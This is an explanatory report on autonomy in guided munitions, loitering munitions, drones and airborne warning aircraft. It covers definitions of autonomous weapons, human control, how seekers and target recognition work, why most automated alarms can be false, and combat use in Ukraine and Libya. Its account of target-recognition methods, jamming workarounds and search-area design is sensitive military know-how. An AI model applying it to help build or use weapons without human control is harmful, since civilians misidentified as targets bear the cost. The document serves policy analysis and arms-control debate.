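# Uncontrolled autonomy in precision munitions, drones and airborne warning aircraft, and its strategic effects

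## What is autonomy in a weapon, and when is it out of human control?

Autonomy in a military system is its ability to carry out a function without further human input once a person has activated it. The function may be as simple as holding a course in wind or as serious as selecting a vehicle and firing on it. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and munitions that search for enemy radars appeared in the 1980s. Software has since taken over more functions in many more kinds of system, including cheap ones, and governments now argue about how much of an attack to leave to software.

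That argument is mainly about three kinds of system. A guided munition, such as a missile or a bomb with steerable fins, destroys itself in a single attack. A drone flies without a crew on board, carries sensors, weapons or both, and may return. An airborne warning aircraft (AWACS or AEW&C) carries a long-range radar that detects threats, and its crew informs and directs other forces, usually without firing anything. Directing them is part of battle management, which means deciding which forces act against which threats, where and when, as a fight unfolds. The categories overlap. A loitering munition, for example, circles an area like a drone until its sensors or its operator find a target, then dives onto it and destroys itself like a missile.

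Engineers use "autonomy" in a much weaker sense than philosophers, who apply it to free agents who make choices and are responsible for them. Lundgren and Wood (2026) insist in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that machines only execute processes, however elaborate. When a missile "selects" a target, its software has compared sensor data with a stored description and found a match close enough to act on.

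### One attack, step by step

Suppose an army wants to destroy a truck-mounted air-defence radar behind the front. It has to find the truck, identify it as the radar (and not a civilian lorry or a decoy), track it as it moves, decide whether, when and with which weapon to attack it, strike it, and assess whether the strike worked. US military planners use a nearly identical list: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Software can take over different steps in each kind of system.

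| Step | Guided munition | Drone | Airborne warning aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The seeker searches a small area late in the flight; a loitering munition searches for much longer | Cameras and other sensors search along a route | Radar searches a very large volume of air |
| Identify | Software compares a signal or image with a stored target type | Automatic target recognition labels objects in sensor data as targets or non-targets | Software sorts radar contacts into friendly, hostile and unknown |
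| Track | The seeker holds its lock | The camera follows the object | Radar follows many contacts at once |
| Decide | People settle this before launch, or a match in the seeker settles it | An operator or onboard software | Software proposes or assigns a target to another force |
| Strike | Terminal guidance steers the last part of the flight | The drone releases a weapon or dives | Other forces strike |
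| Assess | Little beyond the last images before impact | The same drone or a second one films the result | Radar shows whether an aircraft or missile has vanished |

People still do much of this work. A typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one small first-person-view drone takes three to six people, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. They include a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Automation removes these jobs bit by bit. Target recognition and navigation aids are already routine in Ukraine, but automating the commander's job is contested.

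The contested steps, selecting a target and applying force to it, are called the critical functions. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, performs both without further human intervention. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself but waits for a person to choose the target is highly automated, but it is not an autonomous weapon. For this reason, Lundgren and Wood prefer to call functions autonomous rather than vehicles. They worry much less about software that tracks a truck a person has already identified than about software that finds the truck for a person to track. That seems right, because a wrong label early in the sequence passes to everyone who acts later.

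### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when each attack needs their approval, on the loop when they can only veto an attack, and out of the loop when they can do neither.

The Switchblade 300, a loitering munition that weighs about 2.5 kilograms and fits in a soldier's backpack, keeps its operator in the loop. Its American manufacturer, AeroVironment, advertises that the operator must approve each strike and can call off the attack, for example if a civilian walks into view. This account comes from *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, which the security researcher Tom Watts submitted to a UK parliamentary inquiry in 2023.

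Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at short range, is the usual example of a human on the loop. The crew switches it to an automatic mode, in which it detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles, and a watching crew member can stop it but may have only seconds to do so. If nobody is watching, the same mode leaves humans out of the loop, and Watts describes it as working without immediate human supervision.

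The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1980s, is designed to operate with people out of the loop, meaning that nobody approves the particular radar it attacks. Its users choose the area and the moment of launch, and the munition then searches for radar emissions and dives on a source.

These terms describe how people use a weapon on a particular occasion, which outsiders can rarely check. A UN panel suggested in 2021 that Turkish Kargu-2 loitering munitions in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, which the manufacturer disputes. Watts, who helped to compile public catalogues of such systems, concludes that outsiders generally cannot verify the operator's part in authorising a strike. Claims that an autonomous weapon has or has not killed someone in combat therefore tend to rest on inference or on a manufacturer's statements.

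### Why a landmine and a homing missile divide the experts

The official definitions look similar. Under the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes weapons with a human on the loop. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, refers to weapons with autonomy in their critical functions, meaning they can select and attack targets without human intervention. Lundgren and Wood treat the two definitions as a single "standard view".

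A landmine shows how wide the standard view is. Once a soldier has armed it, whoever steps on it sets it off, with no further human approval. Lundgren and Wood accept that this makes a mine an autonomous weapon under the standard view. The Pentagon avoids that result by excluding mines from its directive, but leaves the definition itself unchanged. By contrast, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes a ban on autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". That wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which suggests that the ICRC regards an autonomous weapon aimed at people as a mobile mine.

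Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on one verb in the definition. In 2025, delegates to talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) argued over whether to include "identify" alongside "select and engage", according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The experts' draft from that December, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), includes all three verbs. Under that wording, a weapon triggered by a pressure plate might not count as autonomous, because the plate arguably identifies nothing.

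Homing missiles are harder to classify. When a ship's crew fires one at an enemy vessel over the horizon, the missile's seeker switches on near the end of the flight and locks onto a ship, so it can be unclear whether the crew or the seeker selected that ship. The Department of Defense classes such missiles as semi-autonomous, meaning that they are intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. To qualify, the crew's tactics and procedures must make it as likely as possible that only those targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. The label therefore depends on what the crew knows and where the other ships are. If the crew fires the same missile into a strait full of mixed traffic, using an hour-old position, the seeker selects the target.

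The American wording also doesn't clearly separate autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets, and semi-autonomous if people *intend* to use it only against targets they selected. A capable homing missile seems to meet both definitions.

The UN experts tried to close this gap in the characterization they agreed on in September 2026. In the UN transcript of the session, the chair says the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair also distinguishes a group of targets that people have selected, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses what to attack. A weapon that chooses targets from a class counts as autonomous even if people defined the class. The Pentagon makes the same distinction, and counts a particular flotilla, but not a type of ship, as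 a specific target group. It is still disputed whether intention can exclude a weapon from the category if it is capable of acting autonomously.

Lundgren and Wood think it is a mistake to look for a single definition of an autonomous weapon. They argue that the standard definition, taken literally, covers combat dogs, human soldiers, and chatbots that single out people online and send them propaganda. Narrower definitions exclude too much. The UK once reserved the term for machines "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it announce that it had no such weapons and wanted none. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood reply that nobody could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully, so this definition rules out lawful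 use from the start. Their objection is too strong, because Taddeo and Blanchard do not require the weapon to be able to rewrite its own rules, and even a simple seeker changes its internal state when it switches from searching to homing.

Their remedy is a short base definition that users can extend. The base covers machine-based weapons that, if they work properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Users then add details such as which functions are autonomous, the level of autonomy, whether the targets are people or objects, and whether the weapon moves. Under this scheme, the mine is a fixed anti-personnel device with a crude trigger, and the missile is a mobile anti-ship weapon with autonomy in its last minutes of flight. This is clearly a better way to describe weapons, but lawyers will find it less useful because a ban or a review requirement has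 to specify which weapons it covers, and the scheme leaves that choice to whoever writes the rule.

None of these definitions fits airborne warning aircraft well, because they all start from the weapon. The US directive does not apply to unarmed platforms. Yet battle-management software on such an aircraft could one day pick a target and assign it to a missile on another aircraft, and neither machine alone would have performed both critical functions. CSIS argues software that assigns targets and determines when to strike them already meets the directive's test, and wants the definition to cover it explicitly. The drawback is again breadth, because the proposal covers any military software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could include much intelligence work. The Pentagon could address this in the update to the directive that a presidential memorandum ordered in June 2026. The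 update was due within 90 days, but no new text appears to be public.

### What would make human control meaningful

A person may approve an attack without controlling much of it. The disputed standard of "meaningful human control" therefore requires people to understand, foresee and be able to limit what a weapon does. Forty-two states endorsed it in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site. The Pentagon prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Watts calls ambiguous and possibly elastic. NATO similarly calls for appropriate judgment and care.

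The dispute over wording reflects a disagreement about when control happens. Turkey told the UN experts in September 2026 that they should not read "control" as constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that a system may act within limits a person authorised earlier. The ICRC also emphasises work done before an attack. It asks for tests in realistic and varied conditions, for predictable identification and selection of targets, and for a ban on use where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects. Unlike Turkey, it wants these demands in a binding treaty, with some targets off limits. Both positions imply that a button press is weak evidence of control. A planner who confines a well-tested weapon to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes may have more control than an operator who has three seconds to judge a blurred picture.

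### Three senses of "uncontrolled"

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that control comes in levels and always belongs to somebody. A commander who launches a Harpy no longer controls which radar it hits, but may still control whether the enemy's air defences are suppressed. People who call a weapon "uncontrolled" may therefore mean any of three things.

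The first is ceded control, which a person has chosen to give up. Phalanx in automatic mode and the Harpy are examples, and both may work exactly as their makers planned. Ceding control can be sensible when a missile is seconds from a ship and nobody has time to deliberate. It is much harder to defend when the targets are people. The ICRC struggles to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of unlawful harm, including to soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender.

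Under nominal control, a person approves the attack or can veto it, but cannot judge whether it is right. This is harder to see from outside. Watts reports that as air-defence operators went from active controllers to passive supervisors, some lost track of the situation and of how the system was selecting targets. This happened partly because the systems were fast and their tasks were complex. The operators were still formally in or on the loop, so the arrangement would have met a rule that requires only human approval.

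In the remaining sense, a weapon is out of human control when it does something nobody intended. The Department of Defense calls the result an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The term includes excessive harm to bystanders. The cause may be a coding error, a decoy, jamming or human error. The department says it aims to reduce such events to acceptable levels while still completing the mission, and states explicitly that this does not mean the lowest possible risk.

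A single attack can involve one or more of these. When a Phalanx destroys the missile it was meant to destroy, the crew has ceded control but nothing has gone wrong. If software mislabels a vehicle and a Switchblade operator approves the strike because the video is too poor to show the mistake, control is nominal and the engagement is unintended, even though a person was in the loop from launch to impact.

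## How do guided munitions pick their targets?

Guided munitions differ widely in how much of the choice of target people leave to software, which can mislabel a target only if it has some choice to make. Some fly to a point on a map. Others follow an object that a person has already picked out. A few search an area and attack whatever matches a stored description.

### Coordinates, a lock or a search

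A GPS-guided bomb flies to coordinates that people have entered, whether or not the target is still there. A laser-guided bomb steers toward a laser spot that an aircrew or soldiers on the ground keep on the target. Neither weapon can identify a target, so when one destroys the wrong building, the likely cause is bad intelligence or bad aim. Good intelligence can also be out of date by the time a cruise missile arrives, because the flight may take several hours.

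A homing weapon follows a signature, such as heat, noise or a radar reflection. Its seeker, a sensor usually in the nose, detects the signature and feeds the steering. If the seeker locks on before launch, the person firing knows which object the weapon will follow. If it locks on after launch, as with the anti-ship missile in the previous section, that person is less certain, because the seeker homes on whatever it finds when it switches on. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) traces this method to the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered toward propeller noise. Some air-to-air missiles work similarly today. The pilot often can't see the enemy aircraft and uses radar data, altitude, speed and identification signals to decide whether to fire.

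Scharre and Horowitz argue that the person still selects the target in such cases, because the missile can't search for long. They compare two weapons that home on radar emissions. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can cover 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour, which takes 2.7 hours, or 36 times as long. A crew that fires a HARM with no particular radar in mind will probably waste it, whereas the Harpy's users only need to expect that a radar will appear somewhere in the area.

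Flight time is a good guide for the two extremes but a rougher one for weapons in between. The ICRC (2016) points out that some missiles fly into a target area, where onboard sensors and programming select something to attack. Even a missile that flies for only a few minutes can pass over many vehicles on a busy road. The number of objects the seeker could mistake for a target is therefore a more useful guide.

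### From launch to impact

On the way to the target area, a munition mostly navigates. It estimates its position with motion sensors and corrects the estimate with satellite signals, while some cruise missiles compare the ground below with a stored map. People normally set the route beforehand and, for a weapon that searches for targets, the limits of the search area.

The seeker then begins to search. A passive seeker picks up energy that comes from the target, such as engine heat or radar pulses, while an active one sends out its own signal and reads the reflection. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that active seekers are more accurate but heavier, shorter in range and easier for enemies to detect. For this reason, some missiles keep the seeker off until the last leg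 of the flight. People then have little time to correct a mistake after the seeker first senses the scene, even if they still have a data link.

Recognition software then separates possible objects from the background, compares each one with stored data, and ranks the matches if there are several. *Target profiles* (2020), by the British disarmament group Article 36, uses the term "target profile" for the sensor conditions under which a weapon applies force. The profile is always cruder than the target its designers have in mind. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that recognition software often identifies tanks by shape and height, so a weapon meant for tanks may also attack other objects of roughly the same shape and size.

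In terminal guidance, the seeker repeatedly measures the target's position while the weapon corrects its course. Some weapons also choose the point of impact. Norway's Naval Strike Missile, for example, can select where on a ship to hit and set its fuze accordingly. Terminal guidance does not correct an earlier error in target selection, so a munition aimed at the wrong vehicle will hit it just as accurately.

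### Fixed signatures and learned ones

Automatic target recognition dates from the 1970s, and for decades it relied on signatures that engineers defined in advance. A radar emission can simply be checked against a stored description, but a ship's shape is more complicated. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, users of the Naval Strike Missile turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional heat models, and the missile's seeker looks for features that reveal the ship's class. The manufacturer, Kongsberg, says the probability of hitting a civilian ship by mistake is close to zero. That may be true in many waters, but the probability must depend on which civilian ships are nearby and how closely they resemble the stored models.

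A weapon that looks for a fixed signature can miss its target when the signature isn't visible, for example because the radar is off or rain has blurred the image. It can also mistake something else with the same signature for the target. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that false detections rise significantly in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds. Even when the match is correct, the weapon has no information about the target's surroundings. A speaker in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, points out that a missile that homes on a radar will hit it even on the roof of a school or hospital. These failures are fairly easy to anticipate because someone wrote the rule, and testers can look for other objects that satisfy it.

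Nobody writes the rule for learned recognition. Engineers show a neural network many labelled images, and training adjusts the network until its labels mostly agree with theirs. A network can learn to recognise a tank from odd angles or half behind a wall, which is hard to capture in a handful of measurements. But it needs images of each target in many settings and kinds of weather, and Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a persistent shortage, made worse because governments classify much of the data. If most of the training pictures show tanks in open fields, the network may partly learn to recognise fields. People can see what goes in and what comes out but struggle to explain the steps between, so they can't easily predict what it will do with a scene unlike its training data. (A later section covers unfamiliar conditions and deliberate deception.)

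Boulanin and Verbruggen wrote in 2017 that militaries had used machine learning for target recognition only in experiments. Companies now sell it for munitions. Dougherty (2026), in *Beast in the Machine*, notes that modern seekers already use image processing to tell a real target from flares and decoys, and calls it "only a short step" from there to selecting a target from among other objects. That fairly describes the engineering, but a missile that chases a bus kills the passengers, while chasing a flare only wastes the missile. Objects on a road also vary far more than flares and decoys do.

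### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a munition's software scans 10,000 objects, of which 100 are true targets. If it finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags only 2% of the other 9,900 objects, it produces 95 true alarms and 198 false ones. Only 32% of the 293 alarms are right.

The reason is that targets are rare. With these error rates, targets must make up about 2% of all objects for half of the alarms to be right, and about 16% for nine in ten to be right. A munition that dives on its first alarm would scan about 34 objects on average before diving, and would dive on the wrong object two times in three.

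The table varies the example. All the numbers are made up, but the arithmetic applies to any recogniser.

| Situation | Objects | True targets | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Clutter raises wrong flags from 2% to 5% | 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Smaller area where people expect most of the targets | 500 | 80 | 76 | 8 | 90% |
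| The same smaller area after the targets have left | 420 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0% |
| One rarer target type, just as easy to confuse | 10,000 | 20 | 19 | 200 | 9% |
| One rarer target type, with wrong flags down to 0.1% | 10,000 | 20 | 19 | 10 | 66% |

A smaller search area helps a great deal, although it leaves out the 20 targets beyond its boundary. It helps only if people know where the targets are. Once the targets drive away, the same software in the same area produces only false alarms, so a time limit matters as much as a boundary on the map.

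Narrowing the target type is less reliable. If a user restricts the weapon to one rare type of vehicle, and the software confuses other vehicles with that type as often as before, the share of correct alarms falls to 9%. The restriction helps when the rarer type also has a more distinctive signature. A rule such as "military vehicles only" is therefore hard to assess without knowing how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones where the weapon will operate.

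### Four weapons, from radar emissions to ships

The Harpy's users set its search area, its route and the kinds of radar it should look for, sometimes in order of priority, and the munition chooses which radar to attack. *HARPY* (2025), a brochure from its Israeli manufacturer, IAI, calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". IAI also advertises on its website that users can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. In that case nobody can have selected the particular radar, so the Harpy is an autonomous weapon even on Scharre and Horowitz's narrow definition.

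A radar emission is a good signature for such a weapon because few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar. Vehicles are harder to recognise, and the way loitering munitions are used seems to reflect that. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen could identify only four operational loitering munitions that could find, track and attack targets on their own, all of them Israeli. Three of the four also had a human-in-the-loop mode. The fully autonomous mode seemed to be reserved for attacks on air defences, while against targets such as armoured vehicles an operator watched and could abort until a few seconds before impact. Azerbaijan reportedly used the human-in-the-loop mode when it hit six Armenian targets with Harops, an upgraded Harpy, in April 2016.

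The American Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was designed without that caution. It was a small jet-powered munition, mainly for attacking tanks and other vehicles, that could loiter for up to 30 minutes and search about 86 square kilometres. People would have chosen the general area and loaded the target shapes in advance. The munition would have measured objects with a laser, compared their three-dimensional shapes with the stored ones, picked the match with the highest priority and set its warhead to suit that target. The projected price was about $30,000 each for a run of 12,000.

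LOCAAS never got past research and development. Boulanin and Verbruggen mention technical and cost problems, but they consider controversy over autonomous targeting a key reason, and the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. The base-rate example suggests that this reluctance also made military sense, because an area of 86 square kilometres can hold thousands of vehicles, and a vehicle's shape is a much less distinctive signature than a radar's pulses.

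Britain's Brimstone missile did enter service, and its search is much more restricted. In *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a squadron leader lists what the crew enters: the target's position, the points where the search starts and stops, the point where the missile destroys itself if it has found nothing, and the mode of attack. CSIS calls the resulting area a "kill box". Inside it, the missile's radar forms detailed images of the ground and its software picks out vehicles of the right kind. In one mode, several missiles fly toward a column of armour and each targets a different vehicle according to its place in the line. In another, 3 to 12 missiles spread out and search different patches of ground. According to Army Technology, onboard software also reduces the chance that two missiles hit the same vehicle.

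Marsh (2014), in a policy brief for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, already called Brimstone's degree of autonomy a matter of contention. Under the UN chair's distinction between a selected group and a class of targets, Brimstone used this way is arguably not an autonomous weapon if the crew has just watched a column enter the kill box, but is one if they only expect armour to be there, even though they could enter the same data in both cases.

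The RAF fired 22 of the missiles in its 2005 evaluation and 21 hit, which is 95%, the same as the detection rate in the example above. But the hit rate doesn't measure how many civilian vehicles the software would flag on an ordinary road. Boulanin and Verbruggen relay a report that Brimstone can reject buses, cars and buildings, but they give no error rate. Newer versions also let a person mark the target with a laser. The manufacturer's datasheet, MBDA's *BRIMSTONE* (2023), recommends using laser and radar together for fast-moving targets in cluttered surroundings. That seems right, since radar alone is least reliable in clutter.

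A ship can move a long way while an anti-ship missile is in the air, so the American LRASM searches for its target near the end of its flight. *Anti-Ship Missile Prototype Successfully Conducts First Solo Test Flight* (2013), from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, describes the missile's first free-flight test in August 2013. The missile followed a planned route for about half the distance, then switched to autonomous guidance, detected a moving, unmanned ship 260 feet long and steered to the desired point on it. Markoff (2014), in *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, described the test quite differently in the *New York Times*, reporting that the missile cut its link to its operators and selected which of three ships to attack.

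Both accounts could be accurate, depending on whether the crew had described one particular ship or only a type of ship. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, a page from the US Navy command that buys the missile, implies a particular ship. It calls the guidance "semi-autonomous" and says it can use less precise information to pinpoint specific targets. On this description, people choose the ship and supply its approximate position, and the missile identifies that ship among those it detects and determines where to hit it.

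The less precise the position, the more the missile has to do on its own. In a second test, which Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, the bomber sent the missile new target data in flight before the missile switched to autonomous guidance. Updates like these shrink the area the missile has to search. But the Navy bought LRASM partly to depend less on data links and GPS when an enemy is jamming them. If jamming blocks the updates, the missile may have to search a larger area without help from its operators.

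### What the munitions of 2025 and 2026 add

Recent munitions go further by using target-recognition software trained on images and by cooperating with other weapons. Most of the evidence comes from companies and armies describing their own products, some of which are not yet in service.

IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes a smaller relative of the Harpy that carries both a radar-homing seeker and a day-and-night camera. The camera lets it attack a radar that has stopped transmitting. The brochure advertises automatic search and engagement of fixed and moving targets "of all types", which leaves unclear whether an operator has to approve each attack. Without that approval, the weapon loses the original Harpy's main safeguard, which is that hardly anything except a radar can trigger it.

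Rafael, another Israeli company, has added machine learning to its Spike missiles, including a loitering version called L-Spike. *AI-Powered Loitering Munition Systems Set New Standard for Battlefield Autonomy* (Egozi), a trade report that draws on Israeli sources, says the weapons can now detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Manufacturers can also buy recognition software instead of building their own. In April 2026 Teledyne FLIR OEM (2026), an American maker of thermal cameras, announced an upgrade of Prism SKR, its targeting software for guided weapons and loitering munitions. A manufacturer that buys such software still has to find out how it performs on its own seeker and against its customers' likely targets. Small attack drones in Ukraine have gone through a similar change much faster, as the next section describes.

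The US Navy wants the next LRASM, the C-3, to have double the range of earlier versions. AI is meant to help it tell targets apart, coordinate attacks and adjust to jamming, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range*. A longer flight gives ships more time to move, so more of them could be in the area the missile searches, and a smaller share of its detections will be correct unless its recognition also improves.

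The US Army's Multiple Simultaneous Engagement Technologies software lets one soldier plan, launch and monitor several missiles at once against one or more targets, and includes a program that finds and tracks targets in images. *Army program aims to defeat multiple battlefield threats simultaneously* (Skelley, 2026), an Army article, reports a hit in a test with a National Guard soldier at the controls. The Army plans to field the software with a new long-range munition in mid-to-late 2027. A soldier monitoring six missiles can give each about a sixth of their attention, so the arrangement will rely more on the software's target labels than a system with one soldier per missile does, even if the soldier approves every target.

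Army researchers are also exploring shells that share information in flight. According to *Army researchers eye AI and machine learning for navigation and guidance* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026), one "leader" in a volley would pass target data to the others, which could then change course and hit different targets. This research is at an early stage, and sharing data could either increase or reduce errors. If the other shells accept the leader's data without checking it, one false label can misdirect several of them. If two munitions had to recognise an object independently before either attacked, the example of 10,000 objects would yield about 90 true alarms and 4 false ones, so 96% would be correct. But two munitions that run the same software on similar images will often make the same mistake, so the real figure would lie somewhere between 32% and 96%.

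## Why are drones becoming autonomous, and what have they done in combat?

Drones carry out about 95% of battlefield strikes in Ukraine, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov estimated (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Most of these drones still have a human pilot, but software increasingly steers them through the last seconds of flight toward a target the pilot has picked. In a few reported attacks, the software picked the target too.

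### Jamming and the shortage of pilots

A small attack drone usually sends video to its pilot by radio and receives steering commands the same way. Jamming drowns both signals in noise. The link tends to be weakest just before impact, when the drone is far from its pilot, low over the ground and near the jammers that protect the target. Breaking Defense (2025), in an article on research by Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, points out that a tired, frightened or poorly trained pilot can also crash a drone short of its target.

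Homing software deals with both problems by steering the drone over the last 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes roughly 4 to 36 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. Even software that often fails can be useful. As an invented example, suppose jamming cuts the link to 60 of every 100 drones on their final approach. At most 40 would reach their targets without the software, but up to 70 would if it completed half of the 60 interrupted attacks.

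Armies can also get around jamming by replacing the drone's radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unrolls a thin glass fibre behind it, so the pilot keeps a clear picture and can call off the attack until the last moment. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that both armies had trouble getting AI drones to work at the front in 2024 and early 2025, and expanded their use of fibre-optic drones instead. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). The cable adds weight, so the drone carries less explosive and has a shorter flight. Still, the success of fibre-optic drones is good evidence that jamming alone doesn't force an army to give up human control, at least within the reach of a cable.

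A cable does not ease the shortage of people. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold because Russia outnumbers Ukraine. In one attack north of Dobropillya, three drones and two armed ground robots killed a five-man Russian squad with no Ukrainian infantry nearby (Noone, 2026, *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*). Operators controlled all the machines, so the attack kept soldiers out of danger but probably saved little labour. An army that flies a hundred drones by hand at once needs a hundred pilots, plus the people who prepare the drones and approve the attacks.

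Russia has a similar problem. It expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, for civilian and military work, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Private drone schools have become an important part of its war effort because they train people and update their courses faster than the state does.

If jamming cuts a drone's link after the pilot has seen the target, software only has to finish the attack. If the link fails earlier, or no pilot is free to watch, software also has to find the target. Militaries are therefore most tempted to let software find targets on long flights and in large attacks.

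McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that these incentives will remove humans from targeting decisions completely. Fibre-optic drones are a reason to doubt that this will happen everywhere. But an army whose drones already carry cameras and computers can add autonomous target selection largely by changing the software, without announcing it.

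### From remote control to target choice

In 2024, pilots steered nearly all of Ukraine's drones until impact. Breaking Defense reports that Kyiv put almost 2 million drones on contract that year, of which only about 10,000, or roughly half a percent, were confirmed to have AI guidance. The true number may have been higher.

With assisted homing, the operator marks an object on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it. Russia's Molniya, a cheap winged drone made largely of foam and plywood, works this way in its basic form. After lock-on, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, and it continues the attack if the link drops. According to CSIS, it doesn't classify the object, so it can't distinguish a tank from a tractor. The operator has to identify the target correctly before locking on.

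A person has selected the target for this kind of drone, so it is not an autonomous weapon. But after the link fails, the operator can no longer call off the attack if a civilian walks into view.

Assisted homing has spread quickly. According to Trench Art, a publication that follows the war, Ukraine began using it on a large scale on short-range drones in 2025 and on longer-range winged drones in 2026. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone now has basic homing as standard. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with about 400 Lancets, a far more expensive loitering munition.

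The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 different systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets, and that more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. These figures don't measure what share of the drones at the front can home in on targets by themselves, although the ministry's stated aim of equipping 100% of them with this ability implies that many still can't.

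The software also works less well than its makers suggest. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms*, a Ukrainian pilot named Bohdan calls AI targeting "still raw, unfinished tech" that struggles with moving vehicles. People may have guided some of the hits credited to software. Lancet's maker reported hits on fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, but Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that the flight path in the video looked more like the work of a human operator.

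Choosing a target requires more of the software. People send the drone to an area or along a route, and it searches for the kinds of objects it has been trained to recognise. Some parts of this process are already in everyday use. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), Ukrainian long-range drones can navigate by terrain when GPS fails, as some cruise missiles do, then identify military equipment on video during the final approach. The defence ministry also has software that detects 70% of the enemy equipment in video from the front, taking an average of 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate. This omission matters more when a drone attacks what it detects than when an analyst checks each detection, for the reasons in the previous section.

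The ministry insists that a human operator makes the final decision on target selection and engagement. For a drone that has lost its link, this can be true only if the operator chose the target before losing it. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a National Guard programmer known as Jack calls the existing capability "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance. An earlier CSIS study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, similarly found that software in the country's drones usually handled separate functions and typically did not find, select and engage a target by itself. Yet Fedorov has also said that Ukraine is testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently.

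| Step | What people still decide | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Everything until impact | Nearly all drones in 2024; still common, and fibre-optic drones make up 70% of the National Guard's | Most drones in 2024; no reliable current share |
| Assisted homing | Which object to attack | Large-scale use on short-range drones since 2025 and on mid-range ones since 2026 | Standard on all mass-produced Molniyas |
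| Target choice | The area or route, and the kinds of target | One claimed test in about 2024; later tests in Crimea | Probably V2U drones since 2025 and some Molniyas in 2026; numbers unknown |
| Coordinated groups | The mission, and sometimes the targets | No confirmed routine use | V2Us reportedly fly in groups of six or seven |

### Libya, 2020

The first widely reported claim that a drone had attacked people by itself comes from Libya. In 2020, forces loyal to the government in Tripoli, with Turkish support, drove back General Khalifa Haftar's forces. A UN panel of experts described the fighting in a March 2021 report, and the key paragraph appears in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The panel wrote that Haftar's retreating soldiers and supply convoys were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft or by autonomous weapons such as the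 Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

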